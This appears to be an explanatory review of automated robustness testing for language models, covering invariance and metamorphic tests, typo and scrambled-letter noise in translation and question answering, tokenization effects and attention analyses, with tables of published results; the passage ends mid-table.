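# Input perturbations and unguided data augmentation as automated ways of finding weaknesses in language models

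## What can an automated test check without being told the right answer?

Natural-language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that deals with human language, including translating text, answering questions about it and sorting it into categories. Most NLP programs now run on language models, which are neural networks that learn the patterns of a language from large amounts of text. These models' mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a model may judge ordinary product reviews well but misjudge nearly every review that contains a double negative. Finding such a cluster by hand takes time and some luck, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

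Two automated methods need very little human effort. Perturbation makes a small change to an existing text, such as a typo, a different name or a rewording, and checks whether the model's output also changes. Unguided data augmentation generates more examples similar to existing ones, without a person specifying what to look for. The target model is the model being tested for weaknesses, and the seed input is the existing text a method starts from.

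### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually measure an NLP model by setting some labelled examples aside before training and counting how many the trained model gets right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that this score often overestimates how well the model performs. Held-out examples rarely cover everything that users will type. They also tend to share the biases of the training data, so a model that has learned a shortcut from the training set can use it on the held-out set too. Developers also can't tell from a single percentage where the errors are.

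Negation shows the problem well. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models of the time, had been trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, BERT misjudged 8.5% and RoBERTa 6.1%. A second test used simple constructed sentences in which a neutral remark separates the negation from the positive word, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." BERT misjudged 74.0% of these and RoBERTa 30.2%. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged between 98.4% and 100%.

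Those systems date from 2019 and 2020, and sentences written to test one construction do not show how often the systems make errors on everyday text. Some of the gap for BERT and RoBERTa may also come from the change of topic from films to airlines. Still, a developer who saw only the 91.5% figure would have had no reason to look for the 74.0% figure.

### The expensive half of a test

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) defines a test as an input together with an expectation about the model's behaviour. For example, we might expect a sentiment model to label "This is so great!!" as positive. If *f* is the target model, *x* the input and *y* the right answer, the test passes when *f(x) = y*.

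Test inputs are easy to find because text is plentiful. The expected output *y* is harder to get because someone has to know the right answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed attempts to automate oracles in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They noted that a tester with neither a formal specification nor a partial automatic check must inspect the output of every test case by hand.

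Testing against known right answers is even harder for large language models, according to Terragni (2026) in *From Untestable to Testable*. Their failures can be rare and can depend on small details of phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model, far more than anyone will pay people to label. Companies that build products on ready-made models often haven't collected labelled training data, so they have none to set aside for testing. For open-ended requests, people may not agree on what counts as a correct answer.

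### Comparing the model with itself

Perturbation avoids the need for *y*. Let *t* be a change that should not matter. The test is then

*f(t(x)) = f(x)*

and the right answer has dropped out of it. The expectation is only that the model gives the same output before and after the change. This is an invariance test. A trivial case from Ribeiro and Lundberg is that "good" and "good." should get the same sentiment label.

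The typo test of Ribeiro and colleagues checks whether a model classifies a tweet's sentiment the same way after a small misspelling. They started with tweets to airlines that had no sentiment labels. A program swapped two neighbouring letters in a tweet, for example turning "no thanks" into "no thakns", and sent both versions to the model. If the model classifies both versions as negative, the test passes. If it switches from negative to neutral and the probability it assigns moves by more than 0.1, the test fails. The test doesn't require knowing whether the tweet really is negative. Across the five systems, the failure rate ranged from 3.8% for RoBERTa to 10.4% for Amazon's service.

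A letter swap that a human reader barely notices can make a larger difference to a model's input. Most language models do not process letters directly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and it may split a misspelt word quite differently from the correct one.

If the typo doesn't change the meaning, the two different labels cannot both be right, so a failed test reveals an error but not which output contains it. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model that answers "positive" to every input will pass every invariance test.

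Software engineers introduced this idea in 1998 as metamorphic testing, which covers more than invariance. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe its general form as a rule that if several inputs are related in a stated way, their outputs should be related in a stated way. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for *x* and −*x*, whatever that result is. They found 191 such rules in 44 papers on language software, and the most common expectation was that the output would stay the same.

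This method is more reliable with numbers than with words. Putting a minus sign in front of a number does exactly what the rule requires, whereas a typo only probably leaves a sentence's meaning intact. In one case from Cho and colleagues, the program misspelt "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul". If a model gets that question wrong, the reported failure is arguably a false alarm.

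Cho and colleagues also measured how much a tester loses by doing without labels. They applied 36 rules, most of them invariance rules, to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models that newer ones have since overtaken, and ran about 560,000 tests. The seed inputs came from datasets with known answers, so the authors could check the label-free verdicts against the labels:

| | Output on the seed input correct | Output on the seed input wrong |
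|---|---|---|
| Label-free test passes | about 53% | about 27% |
| Label-free test fails | about 11% | about 10% |

The right-hand column matters most. It covers the roughly 37% of tests in which the model answered the seed input wrongly, and the label-free test flagged only about a quarter of those. This is probably because a model that gets the original wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way. The 11% in the other column count in the method's favour, since checking the seed answer against its label would have missed them. Some are false alarms, though. When the authors checked more than 900 reported failures by hand, they judged 62% to be real.

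Deciding whether two outputs are "the same" is trivial when there are only three sentiment labels, but it can be hard for translations, because two translations of a sentence can differ and both be good. Researchers in machine translation therefore often use BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 on how closely it matches a human reference, based on the words and short phrases they share. BLEU requires a right answer, because somebody has to write the reference. An experimenter who adds typos to a sentence and scores the new translation against the old reference assumes that the typos have not changed the right answer.

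### Which tests can a machine write?

*Beyond Accuracy* also introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing NLP models, which sorts tests into three types by their expectation.

| Test type in CheckList | Expectation | Example for a sentiment model | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | A fixed output | "The food is not poor." should come out positive or neutral | The sentence pattern and its right answer |
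| Invariance test | No change | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about flights should make no difference | The kind of change |
| Directional expectation test | A change in a stated direction, or none against it | Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive | The added phrases and the direction |

A machine cannot write the first type of test unaided, but it can produce many of them from a pattern that a person has written. Given a pattern with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, CheckList fills the slots in every combination to produce hundreds of sentences. The person who wrote the pattern still supplies the answer they all share.

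Directional tests can find failures using unlabelled text. After the program added a clearly negative phrase to a tweet, Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. But someone has to choose phrases with a known effect on the task, and a negative phrase that should lower a sentiment score has no obvious effect on a translation.

Invariance tests come closest to running without human input. A typo generator works on any text, and for most tasks the model's output should stay the same. A person still has to decide in advance that the change should not matter, and that decision does not always carry over from one task to another. Swapping one country for another should not affect the sentiment of a tweet, but if the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them should change the answer. Terragni points out that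 the method takes little human effort because a person makes this decision once and a program can then apply it to any number of texts.

People who choose their own tests don't write only the type that takes the least effort. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial sentiment models. The team came up with roughly 30 tests. Half were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between the other two types. The proportions are weak evidence because they come from one team, using a method that suggested all three types.

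### Generating examples, and what "unguided" excludes

Data augmentation began as a way to get more training data. A program perturbs existing examples or has a language model write new ones in the same style. The tools overlap heavily with those for testing. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library in which the same word swaps and character edits can be used to attack a model or enlarge its training set.

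"Unguided" means that neither a person's specification nor feedback from the target model's own failures steers the augmentation. Somebody who writes a CheckList pattern about negation gives the first kind of guidance by choosing what to test. TextAttack's augmentation command is unguided because it adds altered copies of the training examples without consulting the target model. Its adversarial training command also runs without a person intervening, but the model's failures guide it, because it periodically makes a fresh set of altered examples aimed at the model's current weaknesses.

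Programs that generate adversarial examples use the same feedback. They try many small changes to a text and keep one that makes the model change its answer. In an example that Morris and colleagues reproduce, a sentiment model rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After a program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the model rated the text negative with 100% confidence.

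Augmentation is mostly used to repair weaknesses rather than to find them. In ordinary software, a failing test points to code that a programmer can correct. Terragni observes that a language model's failures can't be located this way, because the cause may lie somewhere among billions of parameters. The common remedy is to train the model further on examples of the kind it got wrong, but this can introduce new faults. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a sentiment model that rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After further training on such statements, it often rated strongly negative ones as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Only another round of testing revealed the new fault. Training on a set of tests also makes them unsuitable for later testing, since their answers are now in the training data.

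Extra training data might fix a weakness that nobody has noticed. The model would then improve without its developers learning what was wrong, so a gain in accuracy after augmentation is poor evidence that augmentation can find weaknesses.

### The judgement of 2022

Ribeiro and Lundberg made a rival tool, AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person picks the good ones. In their paper's introduction, they divided existing methods into two groups. The first, which includes CheckList, error analysis and crowdsourcing, depends on human creativity and a great deal of labour. The second, "fully automated approaches", includes perturbations, automatic adversarial examples and unguided data augmentation. For unguided data augmentation, they cited two 2021 papers that use the language model GPT-3. One of them, GPT3Mix, has GPT-3 write new training examples from existing ones.

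They considered automated methods "severely restricted to specific kinds of problems". Their one example was a 2018 method for generating adversarial examples, which Ribeiro had helped develop and which deals only with inconsistent answers to paraphrases. They granted that existing approaches are useful, but objected that none of them, including those that rely on people, lets a single user easily specify, discover and fix unwanted behaviour.

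## How much do typos and scrambled letters damage a model's output?

When tweets contained one typo each, the sentiment models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested failed at most about a tenth of the time. In an earlier experiment, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three translation systems on misspelt text, and their translations were close to worthless. For years afterwards, most researchers believed that neural translation could not cope with typos. The results differ partly because Belinkov and Bisk put an error in every word long enough to take one, rather than one in each tweet.

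### An error in every word

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, each paired with an English version. They perturbed the foreign text, ran it through a system and used BLEU to score the output against the unchanged English version. Each language's test set had between 800 and 1,400 sentences.

The three systems work with different units. Char2char both takes in a sentence and produces its translation letter by letter. Nematus works with pieces of words. CharCNN works with whole words but computes its representation of each word from the letters. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves on the TED talks. For German and Czech, they also used published versions of char2char and Nematus, which were among the best systems of the time.

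They made four kinds of synthetic noise:

| Noise | What the program does to a word | "noise" becomes | Words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters, but never the first or last | "nosie" | Four letters or longer |
| Middle Random | Shuffles all the letters except the first and last | "nisoe" | Four letters or longer |
| Fully Random | Shuffles all the letters | "iones" | All |
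| Keyboard Typo | Replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | "noide" | All |

The natural noise consisted of errors that people had really made. The researchers had no collection of misspelt texts with translations, so they built a lookup table of words and their recorded misspellings. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' texts, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. The program replaced each word in the test text that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random.

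The BLEU scores for German were:

| System | Clean text | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Every system lost more than half its score under each of these types of noise, and Nematus lost 98% of its score to keyboard typos. The French and Czech results look similar. Shuffling all the middle letters of a word did little more damage than a single swap. Shuffling cut charCNN's French score from 42.54 to 9.71, and a single swap cut it to 10.52.

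These drops count as failures only if the perturbed text still means the same to a reader. Belinkov and Bisk pointed to an internet meme, a paragraph with the middle letters of each word shuffled, which people can usually read. They gave a German version to a native speaker who did not know the meme and who translated it without trouble. Nematus left most of the words in German, and char2char's output began "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten". One reader and one sentence are weak evidence of how well people read scrambled text, and scrambling slowed reading by 11% in an experiment that Belinkov and Bisk cite.

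Fully Random noise, which shuffles every letter in a word, is harder to defend as a change that should not matter. It can turn the German word *ein* ("a") into *nie* ("never"), and a correct translation of the new sentence then no longer matches the reference. Belinkov and Bisk call this noise extreme and included it for completeness, so the near-zero scores in that column deserve little weight.

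### Comparing the doses

Natural noise appears the mildest kind in the table, but it altered far fewer words than keyboard noise. The lookup table of real errors had entries for 40% of the words in the German test text, 41% in the French and 51% in the Czech, whereas keyboard noise altered every word. For charCNN on German, natural errors in 40% of the words lowered the score by 60%, and keyboard errors in every word lowered it by 82%. Real errors may therefore do at least as much harm per altered word as random keyboard errors.

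That comparison would be more reliable if damage grew in proportion to the amount of noise, but it may not. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of German words they altered for Nematus and char2char, and reported that even small amounts of noise caused substantial drops in translation quality. The first few errors in a sentence may do more damage than later ones, because later errors have less correct output left to affect.

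Even 40% is far more than people produce. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested newer systems on Reddit posts in which an estimated 2.18% of the English words are misspelled. In the tweets they used, 6.9% of the English words and 8.9% of the German ones had nonstandard spellings, some of which were probably deliberate abbreviations. The TED-talk scores are therefore better evidence of how the systems behave under stress than of what their users would have seen.

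### The errors people really make

Natural errors differ from synthetic ones in both kind and number. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to how words sound, as when someone writes *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* ("nevertheless"), which is pronounced the same. Another 32% were missing a letter, as in *Babysiter*. The rest included wrong verb endings, extra letters and swapped letters.

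None of the four synthetic noises imitates pronunciation or drops letters, so they miss about two thirds of the sample. With a sample of only 40, either share could be off by 15 percentage points, but that isn't enough to explain the mismatch. Part of the mismatch is easy to fix, because a program can delete a letter as easily as swap two. Errors of sound are harder to generate because the program needs information about how the language is pronounced. The mismatch is also consistent with the paper's retraining experiments, in which systems trained only on synthetic noise still translated natural errors badly.

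If the trouble is spelling, a spell checker is the obvious remedy. Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with natural errors through Google Translate, then corrected them with Google's own spell checker, always accepting its first suggestion, and translated them again. The BLEU scores were:

| Language | Clean text | With natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
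| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Automatically accepting the spell checker's first suggestion recovered 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many endings, and the checker often offered a long list of them, so the first suggestion was unlikely to be right. Many of the French errors were wrong accents, wrong verb forms or words that sound like the right one. Such an error can be a correctly spelt word, which a checker that looks at one word at a time will miss. A writer choosing among the suggestions would presumably have done better.

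Natural typos still hurt the performance of recent small language models. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), typos taken from Wikipedia edits lowered performance in six languages. They affected every model in the study, but the largest had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

### Newer translation systems

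Peters and Martins revisited the question with newer systems and varied the amount of noise in the input. They compared four systems. OPUS represents the older kind, small networks of 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB is a much larger translation model that covers 202 languages. Tower is a general language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT.

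The researchers put errors into between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set, using one kind of error at a time: swapped letters, a deleted letter, a doubled letter or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that rates a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a human reference. COMET always received the clean source, so the typos could affect the score only by changing the translation.

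To put the results into one number per system, they fitted a straight line. If *p* is the share of words with an error and *d(p)* is the number of COMET points lost, the line is

*d(p) = s · p*

and the slope *s* estimates how many points a system would lose with an error in every word. For German into English, the results were:

| System | COMET on clean text | Loss *s*: swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
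|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | 65.80 | 54.17 | 35.17 | 64.46 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | 18.20 | 16.51 | 4.02 | 20.17 |
| Tower | 89.62 | 28.54 | 19.34 | 4.13 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 6.55 | 1.36 | 9.17 |

On clean text, the four systems are within 1.4 points of each other. With swapped letters, OPUS loses 15 times as many points as GPT-3.5. BLEU and COMET use different scales, so these losses aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. But OPUS, like Nematus, is a conventional system, and heavy noise still severely damages its output. The larger systems mostly avoid such severe damage, though the improvement varies by language. When translating from Korean, GPT-3.5 loses 20.89 points to swaps, almost as many as NLLB.

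None of the open models in the comparison uses a technique designed to make it robust to typos, though they may have seen typos in training, since web text is full of them. Size and the number of languages do not explain the change in robustness either. Peters and Martins added two more multilingual models of similar size, a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB and the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M. The smaller NLLB was about as robust as the large one, while M2M degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

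The differences between the models are smaller at the 2.18% rate of misspelling found in Reddit posts. At that rate, the English-to-French slopes give a loss of about 1.5 COMET points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. These estimates assume that the loss stays linear at very low rates and that real misspellings do as much harm as swaps. The older results give some reason to doubt both assumptions.

Tweets offer a more direct check. Peters and Martins used a dataset that pairs tweets with versions cleaned up by hand but has no human translations. They therefore translated both versions of each tweet and measured how similar the two outputs were, which is an invariance test with a graded score instead of a pass or fail. They also used a program, *QE*, that estimates the quality of a translation without a reference. Where *x* is the clean tweet, *y* its translation and *y′* the translation of the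 original noisy tweet, the loss is

*QE(x, y) − QE(x, y′)*

For German into English this came to 4.04 points for OPUS, 2.70 for NLLB, 2.18 for Tower and 1.32 for GPT-3.5. The best and worst systems on real text were the same as with synthetic typos, but the order of Tower and NLLB was reversed.

Spell checking also helps the newer systems less. When at least half the English words contained a synthetic error, a neural spelling corrector improved OPUS's translations into French by more than 40 COMET points but made GPT-3.5's slightly worse. On the Reddit posts, correcting the text first lowered the scores of all four systems by about a point or more, because the corrector's own mistakes outweigh its help when there are few errors to fix. With Tower, the corrector improved the translation of 29.2% of the sentences and damaged 34.5%.

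The failures that remain may be harder to notice. As more swaps were added to French text, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, but the translations became less accurate. Fluent English gives a user who can't read French no warning of the errors, whereas the untranslated German in Nematus's output was at least a visible sign of trouble.

### Typos in exam questions

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the best evidence on more recent models comes from question answering. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) perturbed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, graduate-level science, logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and general academic knowledge. The benchmarks include correct answers, so the damage is measured as lost accuracy.

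The dose was heavy. They set the probability of a typo at 50% per word and 50% per character, which probably leaves about half the words with at least one error, many times the rate in the Reddit posts. The program did not touch equations. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, was as follows for six of the eight models:

| Model | Clean questions | With typos | Points lost |
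|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 74.36% | 4.28 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 64.65% | 9.32 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 81.53% | 73.99% | 7.54 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 75.71% | 66.44% | 9.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.41% | 58.92% | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.48% | 34.16% | 9.32 |

These losses can't be compared directly with the much larger drops in translation scores from 2017, because the tasks are too different. A model may need to read only a few words to answer a multiple-choice question, but it has to get every word right in a translation. Random guessing would also get about a quarter of the questions right, so accuracy has less room to fall.

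Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive to such changes as smaller open ones. The evidence for typos is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the fewest points of any model, about half as many as most of the others. GPT-5 lost as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but it was run with its reasoning set to the minimum and scored below the smallest Qwen even on clean questions. Romanou and colleagues regard its scores as a lower bound on what it can do. Losses also varied widely between benchmarks. On MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, Claude lost only about two points to typos. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, for which these figures are at most a rough guide.

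Other changes can hurt a model more than typos do. Claude lost 6.49 points when the program inserted runs of extra spaces and 4.56 when the program removed common words such as "the" and "of".

A model might work out what a misspelt question means if it can think first. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to write out its reasoning before answering questions with typos, missing common words or extra spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy in general, but did little to close the gap between clean and perturbed questions, which fell from an average of 2.79 points to 2.38. Both figures are smaller than the losses above, at least partly because this analysis left out questions for which a program couldn't extract an answer from the output.

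Checking that the perturbed questions still have the same answers matters more at this dose than it would with one typo per question. Three experts and a language model checked samples of the changes most likely to alter the meaning, including typos. The language model flagged only five of 2,400 questions as spoilt. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but probably a slight underestimate. The experts and the language model had the original question beside the perturbed one, which makes a misspelt word much easier to read, while the models under test had only the misspelt version.

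### Tasks where one error spreads

Typos hurt performance much more on some tasks than on multiple choice. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares several tasks at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At 10%, the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did on clean text. They lost more accuracy on school mathematics problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Misreading a number or relation early in such a problem can make every later step wrong, while a model can often judge two sentences from the words that are still legible. Larger models scored higher overall but also lost accuracy.

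The sharpest drops in *Brittlebench* were on coding tasks. After changes to individual words, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's score on a set of programming tasks fell from 37.20% to 0.92%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's fell from 47.56% to 1.83%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models had copied the errors into their programs. For example, when a perturbation split the word "number", the output contained "numbe r", and the program would not run even though its logic was sound.

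It is debatable whether these are weaknesses of the models. If a prompt misspells a variable name, the user may need the model to repeat the misspelling exactly, because the rest of the program might use it too. This doesn't apply to a space in the middle of a name, since no program could run with it. It is much safer to assume that a small change to a word should not matter in an exam question than in code.

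### What an average drop leaves out

A fall in accuracy is a net figure. If typos make a model get ten questions wrong that it had right and seven right that it had wrong, its accuracy falls by only three questions, although 17 verdicts have changed. To capture this, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly. Then

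*V(item) = the variance of pᵢ across questions*

*V(prompt) = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*

and the brittleness score is *V(prompt)* divided by the sum of the two. Suppose that two models both get 80% of all their answers right. One of them answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly in every version and the other 20 wrongly in every version, so its brittleness is 0. The other model answers each question correctly in four versions out of five. Its brittleness is 1, because nothing depends on which question it gets and everything depends on the wording.

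Across all their perturbations, of which typos are only one, the score was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. Some of that may be randomness, because they ran each version of a question only once, so an answer that would have varied anyway counts as an effect of the wording. A harsher set of perturbations would also raise the score. The score doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another, which an invariance test would catch.

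### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, give developers a reason to test models on noisy text rather than assume that the most accurate model on clean text is also the most robust. They tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 500 requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the model had to choose one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. A program then added random typos to the requests by substituting, inserting and deleting characters.

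For the 28 models that had more than 30% of the clean requests right, the loss from typos ranged from 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy on clean requests | Points lost to typos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 |

Qwen2, the most accurate model on clean requests, lost nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5, a model of the same size from the next generation. With typos, Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher, at about 61% to Qwen2's 60%. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of typos, so the exact figures would change with another. Qwen2.5's loss of 1.3 points on 500 requests is only six or seven answers, but the ten-point gap between the two models' losses is probably too large to be luck. It shows that the most accurate model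 need not be the most robust, though more accurate models may still tend to hold up better.

Some of the differences may come from the test conditions. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before answering, and Ganesh and colleagues cut off every output after 20 tokens. A smaller model of the same type scored zero on clean requests for that reason alone. If a typo makes the larger model more likely to start reasoning aloud, its output would be cut off before it reached an answer and marked wrong.

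Their other perturbations did much less damage. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Putting everything in lower case did not change the accuracy of any of the 28 models by even a tenth of a point. We would expect such an exact zero if the requests had no capital letters to begin with. In that case, the perturbation changed nothing and the result is not evidence of robustness.

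When *Brittlebench* ranked its six open models on one benchmark at a time, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. When scores were averaged over all six benchmarks, typos did not change the order of those models, though they did move Claude Opus 4.5 from just behind the largest Qwen to just ahead of it. Rankings seem to be fragile mainly when models score similarly or the test is narrow, which is usually the case for developers choosing among similar models for one task.

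## Why do typos confuse models, and which errors matter in which language?

The usual explanation begins with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Mistral 7B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has one of about 256,000. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer builds everything else from shorter tokens. The model learns a set of numbers for each token during training and processes those numbers instead of the letters.

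Suppose a simplified vocabulary contains "problem", "por", "ble" and "m". The tokenizer turns "problem" into one token, but it has to split the typo "porblem" into "por", "ble" and "m" because no entry matches the whole word. A real tokenizer may split the word elsewhere, but the effect is similar. The model receives three sets of numbers instead of one. None of them represents the meaning of "problem", and the model has rarely seen them together, so it has to work out the intended word from the pieces and the context.

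*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a set of school mathematics problems. Typos in about a tenth of the words lengthened one problem from 48 tokens to 63, and Llama 3.1 answered 4 instead of 14. But a typo changes a word's spelling as well as how it is split into tokens, and either change could have caused the error.

### Same spelling, different pieces

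Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, separated the effect of spelling from the effect of tokenization by changing only how the text was split into tokens. They call this retokenization. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "probable" could be one token or "prob" followed by "able". If the unusual split changes a model's output, the spelling can't be the cause, because every letter is the same.

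Most of their experiments used OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one, they gave it a passage in an unusual split, followed by the same passage in the normal split. They then measured how surprising the model found each token of the second copy:

*surprise = −log P(token | everything before it)*

Without a first copy, the average was about 2.5. With the retokenized copy it fell to about 0.06, so the model could recover nearly all of the text from unfamiliar pieces. The task was easier because the prompt included a statement that the two texts were identical. Versions of the model saved earlier in training benefited less from the copy, so models seem to learn this skill gradually.

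On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the model still failed more often when the text was split into tokens in unusual ways (retokenization). Jain and colleagues also tried typos, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or doubling it. Typos caused more failures than clean text but fewer than retokenization, which seems odd at first, because a typo changes the spelling and usually the split too.

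They suggest that visible changes to the wording lead the model to try more varied solutions, so that one of several attempts is more likely to succeed. But typos also caused fewer failures per attempt, which variety alone would not explain. A more likely explanation is that retokenization broke up more of the text. Retokenized prompts contained more tokens than prompts with typos, and the typos appeared only in the English description of each task. The experiment shows that an unusual split can cause failures by itself, but measuring how much of a typo's damage comes from the split would require comparing typos and retokenizations that break up the text equally.

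### Typos against filler words

A misspelt prompt is also longer in tokens, and length might be what hurts. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing typos with filler such as "um" and "you know", which lengthens a prompt but leaves its words intact. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. At the severity they report most fully, 0.1, the program altered one character in 10% of the words. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was:

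| Benchmark | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions on a passage | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Filler made almost no difference, so extra length is not the main problem. Swapped letters harmmed multi-step reasoning most, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, lowering GSM8K scores by 24 points, but errors from neighbouring keys lowered scores more on PIQA than on GSM8K. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and these errors removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

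They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each benchmark. With reasoning switched off, neighbouring-key typos lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, a loss of 9.3 percentage points. In thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, it lost 14.7 points. This was the study's largest loss from such typos, though Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 14.6 points.

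Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap between thinking mode and the mode without reasoning is 22 answers out of 400, and HellaSwag contributes 17 of them. On PIQA, thinking mode lost only half as much as the other mode. A larger sample could easily change the ratio of 1.6.

The loss also varies widely within the study. Four experiments tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K questions with neighbouring-key errors at severity 0.1. Its score fell by 18 points in the main experiment, 5 in another, and 16 and 38 in two smaller ones. The experiments used different samples of questions and, in some cases, different prompts. Chance explains some of the spread, since two of the samples had only 100 questions, but probably not all of it. A single figure for the loss from typos is therefore uncertain even when the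 model, benchmark and nominal amount of noise are fixed.

### Do the fragments draw attention away?

As a language model processes each token, a mechanism called attention gives weights to the other tokens it has read, and these weights determine how much each one contributes. Zhu and colleagues propose that typos confuse models through "attention diversion", in which the fragments of misspelt words take up weight that should have gone to the informative words.

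The amount of attention a model diverts to corrupted tokens is a poor guide to how much the errors harm it. With swapped letters at severity 0.1, Qwen 3.5 put 31% of its attention on the corrupted tokens, far more than their share of the text. Llama 3.1 put only 10% there, about the proportion of words the program had altered, so its attention was not clearly diverted. Yet Llama lost more accuracy than Qwen to neighbouring-key errors. The models also put less attention on the corrupted tokens in GSM8K than in BoolQ, although swapped letters did much more damage in GSM8K.

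A more direct test was to repair parts of the model's processing and see whether accuracy returned. Zhu and colleagues ran each model on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters. They replaced the attention weights with those from the clean problem, or the numbers representing the misspelt tokens with those of the original tokens, or both. They measured

*recovery = (A_repaired − A_typos) / (A_clean − A_typos)*

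where *A* is accuracy. A recovery of 100% means that the repair undid all the damage, and a negative figure means that it made matters worse.

| Repaired | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
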